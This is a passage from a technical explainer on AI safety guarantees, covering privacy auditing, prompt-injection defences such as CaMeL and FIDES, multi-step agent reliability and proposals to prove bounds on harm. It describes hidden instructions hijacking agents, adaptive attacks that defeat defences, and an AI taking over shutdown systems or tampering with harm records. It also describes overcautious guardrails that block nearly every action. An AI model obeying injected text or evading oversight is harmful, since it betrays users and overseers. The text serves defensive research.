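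Private training has another drawback that these scores don't measure. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that a privately trained model makes up false facts rather than just leaving out rare ones. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from before 2022, on Wikipedia articles that included some about newer AI products, then asked it to write those articles. Without noise, 37.7% of its claims were correct, as judged by another language model. The share was 33.8% with ε = 16. With ε = 8 it was 31.6%, no better than the original GPT-J's 32.9%, so the noise had apparently erased any benefit of training on the articles.

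VaultGemma also produced more false statements than the ordinary Gemma models. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that noise flattens the model's probabilities, which makes wrong continuations more likely. For a hospital that wants to train on patient records, false statements could be a worse problem than a low trivia score.

### Auditing from below

The proof gives an upper limit on ε, and an audit gives a lower one. The auditor plants made-up examples, known as canaries, in the training data and holds back others like them. After training, the auditor tries to tell which canaries the model has seen. Rearranging the earlier inequality gives

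> ε ≥ ln((share of planted canaries flagged − δ) / share of absent canaries flagged).

Both shares come from a limited number of trials, so the auditor uses a lower Clopper-Pearson limit for the first and an upper one for the second. This gives a lower bound on ε at a stated confidence level. If this bound exceeds the ε the developers claim to have proved, the proof or the code is almost certainly wrong.

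A test contradicted the ε of 0.21 that developers had claimed for a new training method. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) used the method to train 100,000 networks on a standard set of handwritten digits, and another 100,000 on the same set plus one mislabelled digit. They guessed that a network had seen the extra digit if its error on that digit was below a threshold. The guess was right for 4,922 of the networks that had seen the digit and wrong for 174 of those that hadn't. If ε were 0.21, 174 wrong guesses should come with at most about 216 right ones.

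After allowing for chance at a confidence level of 99.99999999%, the two shares were at least 4.491% and at most 0.274%, so

> ε ≥ ln((0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274) ≈ 2.8.

The code wrongly divided the noise by the batch size, which made the noise 4,096 times too small. The proof was correct, but it did not apply to the program, which ran a different algorithm. Tramèr and colleagues note that training 1,000 networks, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the claim at 99% confidence.

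Training a large language model even 1,000 times for an audit would be too expensive, so newer methods use thousands of canaries in a single training run. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the most precise of these methods and uses it to audit an image classifier with a proved ε of 8, using 5,000 canaries. Each canary acts on a single parameter, and the auditor adds up that parameter's noisy updates over all 2,500 steps. The totals for planted and absent canaries form two overlapping bell curves, which are further apart when the training leaks more. In the paper's statistical model, their centres are about 1.6 standard deviations apart.

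The audit gave a lower bound of 6.65 on the true ε at 95% confidence, and the proof gives an upper bound of 8. Two earlier methods reached only 3.3 and 4.7 under the same conditions, partly because they reduce each canary's total to a yes-or-no guess. But the tighter bound's confidence level depends on the assumption that the totals follow bell curves. The auditor also sees every intermediate update. Someone who can only chat with the finished model would learn less, so an audit from that position would give a lower bound further below 8.

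Agrawal and colleagues then introduced three programming errors modelled on real ones, such as doubling the number of steps without increasing the noise. The code still reported an ε of 8, but the true values were between 12 and 22. The researchers' lower bounds of 9.8, 15.8 and 16.2 were all above 8, which exposed all three errors. Of the two earlier methods, one caught two errors and the other caught none.

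Such errors are common. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) checked 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations. Their tool runs a program on two datasets that differ in one record, and replays the noisy results of the first run in the second. Any other calculation that is supposed to be independent of the data should then give the same result in both runs. If it doesn't, private data has leaked into it, and the developer can see where.

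Canaries for language models are harder to design. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues explain in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) that an ordinary-looking example leaves little trace, while random gibberish may be too strange for limited fine-tuning to learn. They had a 12-billion-parameter model write unusual but readable emails, and planted 3,000 of them among real ones. The number of canaries also limits what an audit can show. Even if the auditor correctly identified all 3,000 planted and 3,000 absent canaries, the formula above would give a lower bound on ε of only about 6.7, at 95% confidence.

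A low result is only weak evidence of safety, because a better canary or attack might have revealed more leakage. The same is true of a low value for the proven lower bound on a model's harmful answers.

### Facts that appear in many documents

VaultGemma's guarantee weakens quickly when information is repeated. If a fact appears in k sequences, the guarantee's ε for that fact rises to 2k. An attacker who wrongly flags 1% of facts that were not in the training data could then correctly flag up to 55% of the facts that appear in two sequences, and up to 99.8% of those that appear in three. Google's sampling could put the same document into the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit.

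This is partly intentional, since a model that learned nothing from repeated information would be useless. But the same mathematics applies to the capital of France and to a private phone number that somebody has copied onto five websites.

Google gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, and it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. By the rule of three, it would reproduce at most about three in a million passages chosen this way. Diwan, Wang and Alabi object in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that most of those passages probably appeared only once in the training data. They tested VaultGemma on 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text, and it completed 7.6% of them exactly. An ordinary Gemma 2 model twice the size completed 10.9%.

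The result is consistent with the guarantee, which at five copies has an ε of 10 and rules out almost nothing. In a separate test, 2 of 200 simple prompts produced details that matched real people. Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether VaultGemma had memorised these details, because its training data is not public.

Noise may protect repeated data better than the formal guarantee implies. Noor and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on data that contained email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing 1 to 50 times. Without noise, two of the models revealed at least half of the items that appeared ten times. With noise at ε = 5, none of the four revealed any items, even those that appeared 50 times. For those items, the formal guarantee has an ε of 250 and is worthless. However, only 80 items appeared 50 times, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the share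 revealed is 3.7% for each model, and it applies only to the attacks the researchers tried.

If developers know which records belong to which person, they can make each person the protected unit and clip that person's combined contribution. Sinha and McKenna recommend this where possible. It would suit a company's customer records, but web text rarely comes with a reliable list of the people it describes.

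## Protecting software agents from instructions hidden in what they read

An email assistant reads messages from strangers, some of whom may be hostile. In a prompt injection attack, someone places an instruction in an email, web page or file in the hope that an AI agent will obey it as if it came from the user. The agent might then send private data to the attacker or make a payment the user didn't request. Language models are prone to this because they receive the user's request and the stranger's email as one continuous text. Simon Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, wrote that nobody knew a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of that text but not in another.

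Developers can try to make the agent recognise or resist such instructions, or they can restrict what it is able to do after reading them.

### Why a measured success rate is not a bound

Developers train a detector to flag hidden instructions, or train the model itself to ignore them, and report how often this works. Many use AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. It measures how many of the user's tasks the agent completes with and without an attack, and how many attacks succeed. *SecOPD* (2026) trains a model to resist hidden instructions and tested it on 949 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal, using a fixed attack that comes with the benchmark.

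Suppose that none of 949 attacks succeeds. The zero-failure bound then puts the success rate at no more than 0.32% with 95% confidence, provided that future attacks are random draws from the same collection. But attackers can discard whatever fails and keep what works, so the test and the threat involve different numbers:

> measured: the average of s(x) over past attacks x
>
> relevant: the maximum of s(x) over all attacks x that someone could write,

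where s(x) is the chance that attack x succeeds. The average can be close to 0 while the maximum is close to 1, and more tests on old attacks only make the average more precise. Old attacks also lose value as evidence once developers train on them, as Google does for the Gemini model behind the agent in its Chrome browser.

Nasr and colleagues found that twelve recent defences failed against attacks adapted to them, according to Dongol's *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026).

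Attackers can also try as often as they like. Willison calls a 99% detection rate a failing grade, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. Detectors and training are still worth having against careless attackers, but they can't support a claim that an agent is safe from determined ones.

### CaMeL plans before it reads

The designers of CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind presented in 2025, accepted that hidden instructions will sometimes fool a model, and limited what can happen when they do. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in her latest email and remind him of tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request like this:

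1. The planner, a model that sees only the user's request, writes a short program. It fetches the latest email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder to that address.
2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and labels the text as untrusted.
3. The reader, a separate model that can't use any tools, finds the address in the email. Its answer must have the form of an email address. The interpreter labels this address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
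4. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a policy under which the recipient must be someone the user trusts. If the address is on the user's list, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter asks her.

An instruction hidden in the email never reaches the planner, so it can't add a step to the program. At most, it can make the reader return a wrong address. Willison proposed the split between planner and reader in 2023, but the DeepMind researchers pointed out that his design did nothing about wrong addresses. They added the labels and policies to deal with this problem, but the reminder could still go to the wrong person on the trusted list.

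The guarantee has the worst-case form:

> for every text x that an outsider could write, no tool call violates the policies.

The guarantee holds even if the model that reads the text follows every hidden instruction. It also covers far more than certificates for text, which allow only a few edits. But the specification covers only which tools run and with what data, so if the user asks for a summary of a web page, whoever wrote the page can still make the summary false.

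The guarantee also assumes that the planner writes the right program and that somebody writes policies that forbid the right things. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds that CaMeL trusts the user's request and the output of some tools. If an attacker controls a trusted tool, the labels are wrong from the start.

The interpreter must also track every value correctly, but Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that it doesn't. CaMeL updates a variable's label when the program changes the variable. But an unchanged variable can also reveal information, because it suggests that the condition for changing it wasn't met. CaMeL also doesn't track the code that restarts a failed program. No theorem rules out such gaps, so CaMeL's guarantee is a strong argument from its design but not yet a proof. Its designers called formalisation a "crucial direction" for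 further work.

### What the policies cost

*ConfGuard* (2026) reports that CaMeL completes 77% of AgentDojo's tasks. Later tests found much lower completion rates once the policies were on. In these tests, Garby and colleagues ran 16 banking tasks three times each, and *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) ran 21 tasks in the messaging program Slack.

| Tasks | Model | Completed with policies | Completed without policies |
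|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 32 of 48 |
| Banking | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 34 of 48 |
| Slack | Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| Slack | Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 of 21 | 16 of 21 |
| Slack | GPT-5.4 | 5 of 21 | 17 of 21 |
| Slack | Claude Sonnet 5 | 4 of 21 | 13 of 21 |

Switching off the policies leaves the planner and reader in place, so the table shows the drop caused by the policies, not by the whole design. Individual results are imprecise. With only 16 different banking tasks, the 95% interval around 37.5% (18 of 48) extends almost 27 percentage points either way. But the drop is large for all six models.

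*SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL on all 97 ordinary tasks in its version of AgentDojo, and it completed 29 (30%). The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's software, which may partly explain why this is below 77%. None of the 629 attacks against CaMeL succeeded. Two less restrictive systems completed 59 tasks each, but at least 20 attacks succeeded against one of them, Progent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, with the older model GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text as an undefended agent on the median task.

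Many of the tasks an agent can no longer complete require actions that a sensible policy forbids. For example, when a user asks an agent to pay an invoice that arrived by email, the amount and the recipient come from untrusted text. The agent could ask the user to confirm, but people who have to approve many actions tend to start approving everything. Willison worries about this, and about users having to write and maintain policies.

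A perfect score against attacks is weaker evidence than it looks. In 97 of the 144 banking attacks that Garby and colleagues examined, the attacker needed a tool that the plan for the user's task would never call. Planning before reading generally defeats these attacks, but two succeeded when CaMeL ran without its policies. In both, the user had asked it to follow the instructions in a file, and the planner wrote a program that could call whichever tool those instructions required. The other 47 attacks test the policies harder, but even if the agent resists all of them in three runs each, the 95% interval for its resistance rate is 92.4% to 100%. The case for CaMeL has to rest on its design, because tests this small can't establish a very low failure rate even for known attacks.

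### Successors with proofs

To close the gaps in the tracking, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, in which every value carries a label and every operation passes it on. They proved that, roughly, for any two untrusted texts u and u′,

> P(trusted result r, given u) = P(trusted result r, given u′).

An attacker who changes the untrusted text can't change the probability of any result the system labels as trusted, a property called noninterference. The theorem allows one leak, because someone may learn a little from whether the program finishes. The proof checker Lean verified the proof, which covers the actual interpreter that calls the language model. This avoids the kind of mismatch between proof and code that made one privacy method's noise 4,096 times too small.

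Some tasks require the agent to act on untrusted data, so a plan can explicitly mark an untrusted value as trusted. The equation then no longer protects that value, but the guarantee for secret data still holds. With this option, the researchers' agent completed 75% of banking runs with GPT-5.2, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs across three models. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file said, and the attacker had changed the file. A system that only tracks where data came from cannot distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one in the same file. Removing the option blocks this attack, but with another model it reduced completed runs from 75% to 62.5%.

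Dongol considers noninterference too strict for private data, because some tasks require an agent to reveal it. An assistant that answers meeting requests, for example, has to share the user's free times. Dongol therefore compares the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and restrictions but never follows instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an attacker can learn no more from it than from the imaginary one.

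One of Dongol's theorems covers software that permanently withdraws every tool a hidden instruction could use when the agent first reads untrusted text. The agent is then secure in this sense against an attacker who sees the content and order of its messages but not their timing. The proof assumes that each obeyed instruction causes a single tool call, and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. It doesn't cover harmful actions that reveal nothing, such as deleting files. An agent that refuses to do anything also counts as secure, so developers have to check separately that the agent is still useful.

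Dongol also shows that users should approve the exact message an agent wants to send. If they approve only the use of the email tool, a hidden instruction could cause the agent to send a different message under that approval.

Nikolaou and colleagues check CaMeL's plan before it runs. Each CaMeL policy applies to a single tool call, so it can't easily express a rule such as "close every incident ticket before you finish". The check translates the plan into a diagram of possible steps and searches all paths through it. If it finds a violation, it returns the offending path so the planner can try again. The diagram includes some paths that could never occur, so the check may reject a safe plan, much as bound propagation can fail to certify a safe network.

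Agents that operate a computer by clicking are harder to protect because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen, whereas a policy can check an email's recipient directly. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that, for these agents, separating the planner from the component that reads untrusted text guarantees which actions can happen and in what order, but doesn't stop that text from influencing the data those actions use.

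### Use in products

In May 2026 Microsoft added a related design, FIDES, to its agent-building toolkit as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes labels for trust and confidentiality, which the software checks before running a sensitive tool. By default, the main model receives only a placeholder for untrusted text, and a separate model without tools reads the actual text.

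The protection depends on the developer labeling the output of the agent's tools. If the developer forgets to label a tool's output, the software treats it as trusted and public. The software can also be overcautious. Once untrusted text enters the conversation, the software normally treats the rest of the run as untrusted, which can block harmless actions or send them to the user for approval.

Google borrowed less from CaMeL for Chrome. The browser's planner still reads web pages, which Google acknowledges makes it vulnerable. A second model, the critic, compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. According to Google Cloud, the critic receives only a description of the action, and the browser restricts the agent to sites relevant to the task. Keeping the page away from the critic should make it harder to fool. But the critic is also a model making a judgement, so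 its reliability must again be measured as a rate.

### Tasks with a thousand steps

Even without an attacker, an agent can go wrong at any step of a long task. If each step succeeds with a probability of 99.9% and the steps are independent, the chance that all 1,000 succeed is

> 0.999^1,000 ≈ 37%.

Steps are rarely independent, since one early mistake can cause many later ones. The union bound does not assume independence. It states that the probability of at least one step failing is at most the sum of the steps' failure probabilities. If each step has a 0.1% chance of failing, the bound for 100 steps is 10%, close to the 9.5% that independence would give. For 1,000 steps the bound is 100%, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100%.

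No better guarantee is possible without knowing how the failures are related. The task succeeds 99.9% of the time if all the failures fall in the same runs, but it might never succeed if no two steps fail in the same run, because every run could then include one failed step.

To guarantee 99% success over 1,000 steps with the union bound, a developer would have to limit each step's failure probability to one in 100,000. By the rule of three, confirming that limit takes about 300,000 independent steps without a failure. Running the same 300,000 steps as 300 complete tasks is better, because only the tasks have to be independent, not the steps within them. If no task fails, the rule of three gives a failure rate of at most 1% per task.

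A worst-case guarantee doesn't weaken as the task gets longer. If an interpreter like CaMeL's checks every tool call correctly, the thousandth call is as well protected as the first, and policy violations add nothing to the total risk of failure.

### Combining the parts of an agent

The same arithmetic applies to the parts of a system, so a system can be less reliable than its weakest part. If one model is right 80% of the time and another 60%, they might both be right only 40% of the time. As an example of a conservative rule, Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* gives two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 a joint score of 0.6, the lower of the two. This rule isn't conservative if the scores are success rates and both models have to be right.

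Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, set out a more careful method. Their example is a care-home robot directed by a language model. A caregiver asks it to visit three rooms, bring water if needed and leave residents alone during rest periods. The robot has three layers of checks:

- The user layer compares the plan with the request and the rules before the robot observes its surroundings. It rejects a plan to enter a room during rest hours.
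- The operational layer checks whether the surroundings are ones in which the robot has permission to act. It blocks a room where a medical procedure is under way.
- The functional layer controls the robot's movements. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

Each layer has a contract, under which its guarantee holds with a certain probability if the previous layer's guarantee holds. The paper's illustrative probabilities are 95%, 90% and 92%. The union bound then gives

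> P(safe) ≥ 1 − (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.08) = 77%.

The chain rule of probability gives an exact value, also without assuming independence:

> P(safe) = P(U) · P(O, given U) · P(F, given U and O) = 0.95 · 0.94 · 0.96 ≈ 86%,

where U, O and F mean that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold. The last two factors are higher than 90% and 92% because the user layer is assumed to remove some plans that would cause trouble later. This formula is useful because each factor belongs to one stage of the robot's work, so in principle a different team could measure each of them.

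The factors are hard to measure, as Bensalem and colleagues admit. Each step depends on earlier ones, so standard methods for independent tests don't apply. The factors must also be measured again whenever the language model or the surroundings change. Layers that share a language model may fail together, but overlapping failures lower the total failure rate here, because every layer has to work. The total would be 10% if the failures overlapped as much as possible and 23% if they never overlapped. Shared failures would be a much bigger problem in a design where one layer is a backup for another.

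The paper's numerical example also has mistakes. It gives a sharper "lower bound" of 83.0%, but the exact value from the same inputs is lower, at 82.6%. The formula for this bound adds back the probability that two layers fail together, which counts a run as safe when all three fail. The chain rule gives 85.7% for what should be the same probability as the 82.6%, so the invented inputs can't all be true of one robot.

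The paper argues that three layers are "structurally required" because the relevant information arrives at three different times, so no single check can cover everything. But it counts one component that does all the checks in sequence as three hidden layers, which makes the claim almost true by definition and so weaker than it sounds. The functional layer, as described, would also have little to do in an email assistant, which has no wheels or arms to control.

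The framework covers only a single agent and would need another layer to check messages between agents. It also focuses more on safety in ordinary use than on attacks. Bensalem and colleagues cite a test in which leading language models failed to notice 12% of requests outside their permitted purpose, and 71% when the requests were disguised. If the operational layer failed 71% of the time, the union bound would guarantee 16% instead of 77%.

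## The proposal to prove a limit on the probability of harm

People can learn from most of the failures described so far. A taxi company that finds a fault, for example, can correct it in every car. Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, worry about failures that nobody could correct afterwards, such as a powerful system taking over the computers used to shut it down. If each decision had a one-in-a-million chance of causing such a failure, and the system made a million independent decisions, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%. These researchers therefore want a standard that holds in the worst case.

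The guarantees only have to rule out malign failures, in which a system keeps working competently towards a goal that nobody intended. A system that performs badly in a strange situation fails in a benign way, because its mistakes don't serve any particular goal. Ruling out only malign failures may be achievable, since a system can make many mistakes without ever working against people.

The case for a worst-case standard is strongest if the AI system itself may be the adversary. Suppose only one plan in a billion would both do serious harm and get past ten human reviewers. A plan picked at random would almost certainly be fine, but a capable system pursuing the harmful outcome would search for such a plan.

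Taken literally, a worst-case standard can be impossible to meet. For any fixed rule that predicts the next coin toss from the earlier ones, there is a sequence of tosses on which the rule is always wrong. The standard can also be trivial to meet, since a system that refuses every request never does anything harmful. A useful standard has to assume the worst about some things and make ordinary assumptions about others. For example, some prediction methods provably do almost as well as the best adviser on a fixed list, whatever happens, but all the advisers may be bad.

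### A specification, a world model and a verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed a standard of this kind for AI systems whose failures could be catastrophic. It has three parts. A specification defines which effects on the world are acceptable. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can check.

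Despite the name, a "guaranteed safe" system may still have some probability of causing harm. Dalrymple and colleagues accept a proof that the system always meets its specification, a proved upper bound on the probability that it doesn't, or an estimate of such a bound that becomes exact with unlimited computing. A proved bound has the form

> for every behaviour the world model allows, P(harm within T steps) ≤ ε.

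The proposal combines a worst-case guarantee with a probabilistic one. The world model can give probabilities for things that engineers have measured, such as how often a valve sticks. For things they can't predict, such as what a person will do next, it can list the possibilities without probabilities, and the verifier then has to check every one.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

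| Part | Lowest level | A level in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: handwritten rules for a few properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
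| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: an automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They think strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 9 verifier proves a sound bound on the probability of failure. A proof that the system never fails is the special case in which that bound is zero.

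The certificate is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

> (1 − ε)^n

over n steps. As with an agent's long task, an ε of 0.1% leaves only 37% over 1,000 steps.

They therefore suggest limiting how long a certificate lasts. A monitor compares what happens with what the model allows, and switches control to a simpler backup controller if they don't match. In some designs, the verifier only has to prove, a few steps ahead, that the backup could still bring the system to safety, rather than that the main AI system is safe over a whole task.

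### A controller in a model with five states

Suppose an AI system controls the chlorine in a town's water. The level can be low, normal or high. The two other states are permanent: "harm", in which overdosed water has reached customers, and "stopped", in which a human operator has taken over. At each step the controller can add chlorine, wait or stop. Stopping always works, and the other actions have these results:

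| Level | If the controller adds chlorine | If it waits |
|---|---|---|
| Low | normal 90%, high 10% | low 100% |
| Normal | high 100% | normal 90%, high 10% |
| High | harm 100% | normal 80%, harm 20% |

A controller that keeps adding chlorine is certain to cause harm within three steps. The engineers therefore put a filter between the controller and the pump that allows adding only when the level is low. To find the highest risk that any controller could cause behind this filter, the verifier works backwards from the end of the task:

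> V_k(s) = the maximum, over permitted actions a, of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{k−1}(s′).

V_k(s) is the greatest possible probability of harm from state s with k steps left. It is always 1 in "harm" and 0 in "stopped".

With one step left, only a high level is dangerous, and the risk is 20%. With two steps left, the risk is still 20% from a high level, and from a low or normal level it is 10% × 20% = 2%. With three steps left and a low level, waiting carries a risk of 2%, while adding chlorine carries a risk of

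> 90% × 2% + 10% × 20% = 3.8%.

So no controller has more than a 3.8% chance of causing harm in three steps, even if it tries to. The proof doesn't involve the controller's network, so it works even for networks too large for verifiers to handle. If the filter also made the controller stop whenever the level was high, the risk would be zero, but the operator would have to step in much more often.

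In practice, the engineers would have to estimate the probabilities in the table. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents...*, show how to allow for errors in such estimates. For each uncertain combination of state and action, they calculate

> β = √((2/n) · ln((2^k − 2) · R / δ)),

where n is the number of observations, k the number of possible outcomes, R the number of such combinations and 1 − δ the confidence level. The verifier then assumes the worst probabilities within that margin, which means moving up to β/2 of the probability towards the most dangerous outcome.

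The chlorine table has three uncertain combinations with two outcomes each. With 1,000 observations of each combination and 95% confidence, β/2 is 4.9 percentage points, and the bound rises from 3.8% to 6.9%. With 100,000 observations of each, the bound is 4.1%. The result combines all three kinds of guarantee because it covers every controller, limits a probability and holds at a stated confidence level.

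### A filter for software agents

Baheri and Wei designed their method for agents that use software tools. An engineer describes the agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it can write files and whether it is in a protected folder. The probabilities come from logs of earlier runs. A program starts with every action allowed and forbids one at a time until the bound meets the chosen limit. It begins with the actions whose removal reduces the risk most for the least loss of usefulness. The program always finds an acceptable filter, because it can forbid everything except stopping if necessary.

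The researchers tested a filter with seven controllers, six of them built on openly available language models, and saw no unsafe outcome in 1,050 runs. By the rule of three, this alone would show only that the average failure rate is below about 0.3%. In a more informative test, the researchers added a hazard that had never appeared in the logs. A simpler method, which treated the logged frequencies as the true probabilities, certified its filter as safe, and the filter then failed. Baheri and Wei's filter did not fail, because their method leaves some probability for every outcome on the engineer's list, even those absent from the logs.

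However, the guarantee no longer holds if a tool can do something that the engineer left off the list. The yes-or-no facts must also capture everything in the agent's history that affects what happens next. If they don't, and the history can shift the outcome probabilities by a total of η at each step, Baheri and Wei calculate that the bound on a task of T steps can rise by Tη/2. For example, an η of 0.01 could add 25 percentage points over 50 steps.

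Like CaMeL's interpreter, the filter restricts actions instead of trying to make the model trustworthy, so a company can replace the model without a new proof, which is useful when companies replace their models every few months. This design also makes Baheri and Wei's work one of the clearest small demonstrations of what Dalrymple and colleagues proposed, although someone still has to write a world model for each new use.

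### Keeping many theories of the world

Nobody can confidently write down a single world model for an AI system with broad tasks. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose keeping many candidate models. They compare this to a committee whose members each have a theory of how the world works. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the most pessimistic member gives an action a 1% chance of harm, the true chance is at most 1%.

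A real committee would always include someone who predicts disaster, so the method ignores theories that the evidence has made implausible. Each theory starts with a prior weight and gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts the data. The software ranks the theories by weight. A theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. If

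> α < δ · (prior weight of the true theory),

then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every action at every moment:

> true P(harm) ≤ the highest P(harm) under any plausible theory.

The proof resembles an argument about gambling. Someone who starts with £1 and plays only fair games, without borrowing, has at most a 5% chance of ever holding £20. Similarly, if the true theory generated the data, 1 divided by its weight does not rise on average as data arrive. The chance that this quantity ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ. If it doesn't grow that much, the true theory's weight stays above δ times its prior weight, which is more than α, so the theory stays in the plausible set.

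Suppose three theories have weights of 90%, 9.9% and 0.1%, and put the chance of harm from a proposed action at 0.1%, 1% and 40% respectively. The weighted average is 0.23%, so a guardrail that used it to reject actions above 1% would allow this one. If the true theory had a prior weight of at least 1% and δ is 5%, α has to be just under 0.05%. The theory that predicts a 40% chance of harm then counts as plausible, and the guardrail rejects the action.

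The bound doesn't require independent data, so it is far more realistic than most of the statistical guarantees discussed earlier. But the true theory has to be among those considered, and the developer has to know a lower limit on its prior weight. With a billion theories of equal prior weight and a δ of 5%, α would have to be below one in 20 billion. Almost every theory that the data had not clearly refuted would then count as plausible, and some of those would probably predict disaster for any action.

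Bengio and colleagues found this kind of overcaution in an experiment. An agent played a ten-armed slot machine that "exploded" if a payout was too high. There were 1,024 theories of how the arms paid, all with the same prior weight, so the 95% guarantee required an α below 0.00005. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to zero, and the machine often exploded when α was close to 1. With values in between, the guardrail performed about as well as averaging over the theories. But the theorem guarantees nothing once α reaches 1/1,024, so the settings that were useful in the experiment seem to lack a guarantee.

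A limit on the risk of each action can also allow a large total risk. If 25 actions each had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion would be 93%, even if the guardrail knew the true theory.

The method has an unusual advantage against an agent that tampers with the record of harm. The theories "this signal appears when harm occurs" and "this signal appears when the system records harm" make the same predictions as long as the recording works. Data collected while it works can't distinguish them, so a guardrail with a small enough α would probably keep both. If tampering is harmful under the true theory, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper.

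Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that safety could improve as computers become more powerful, because the software could calculate the weights more accurately. This is attractive because greater computing power is usually seen as a source of danger. But for any realistic task, a neural network would have to estimate the weights, and an agent might learn to propose the actions whose risk the network underestimates. Bengio and colleagues list this among their open problems, along with finding the most pessimistic plausible theory quickly enough and turning a specification in ordinary language into a probability.

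### The British programme

The largest public attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was for advanced AI to control systems in areas such as energy under mathematical guarantees. Its success was supposed to help persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

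The programme has since changed a great deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI models had improved faster than he expected. He had planned to fund a team to train specialised models for writing world models and proofs, but now expected ordinary models to acquire many of those skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for formal verification. It also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the original plan assumed companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which proved false.

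Nora Ammann, who took over as director, published a new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. She writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme now aims to make society more resilient. The toolkit is still meant to handle specifications such as an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, in September 2026 the programme was offering rolling funding for cybersecurity, and some of the theory projects had finished while others were still under way. The programme ends in late 2027.

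Its work on physical systems seems to be at an early stage. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in medicine supply, built mathematical models of the supply chain and identified promising uses of AI. It was still working with companies to build and test the tools. This is useful preparation, but it doesn't yet show that an AI system can run a real supply chain with a proved limit on harm.

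### Whether AI has made proofs cheaper

The programme's strategy depends on AI greatly reducing the work that proofs require. Engineers have long known how to verify important software. In HACMS, an American military research programme, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system) withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter with a crew. But Ammann notes that the work needed for a proof has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system.

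A computer can check a formal proof, so it doesn't matter if the AI that wrote it is unreliable. Dalrymple adds that a proof is harder to cheat on than a set of tests, because it has to cover every case. AI can also help build the verification tools, as it did with Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 verification competition.

Writing proofs has therefore almost certainly become cheaper, but it's harder to say whether verified systems have become cheaper too. Ammann's plan still presents cheaper verification as something the programme needs to demonstrate. It also says that verification has not kept up with the speed at which AI writes software. As an example of that speed, it cites a model that rewrote a 16,000-line software toolkit on its own, a job that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

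As proofs become easier to write, more of the remaining work is also in examining the specification and the assumptions, which people still have to do. These may take up a few pages for a cryptographic program, but for a town's water supply they have to cover pumps, pipes, sensors and people. Writing proofs faster doesn't make the probabilities in the world model more accurate.

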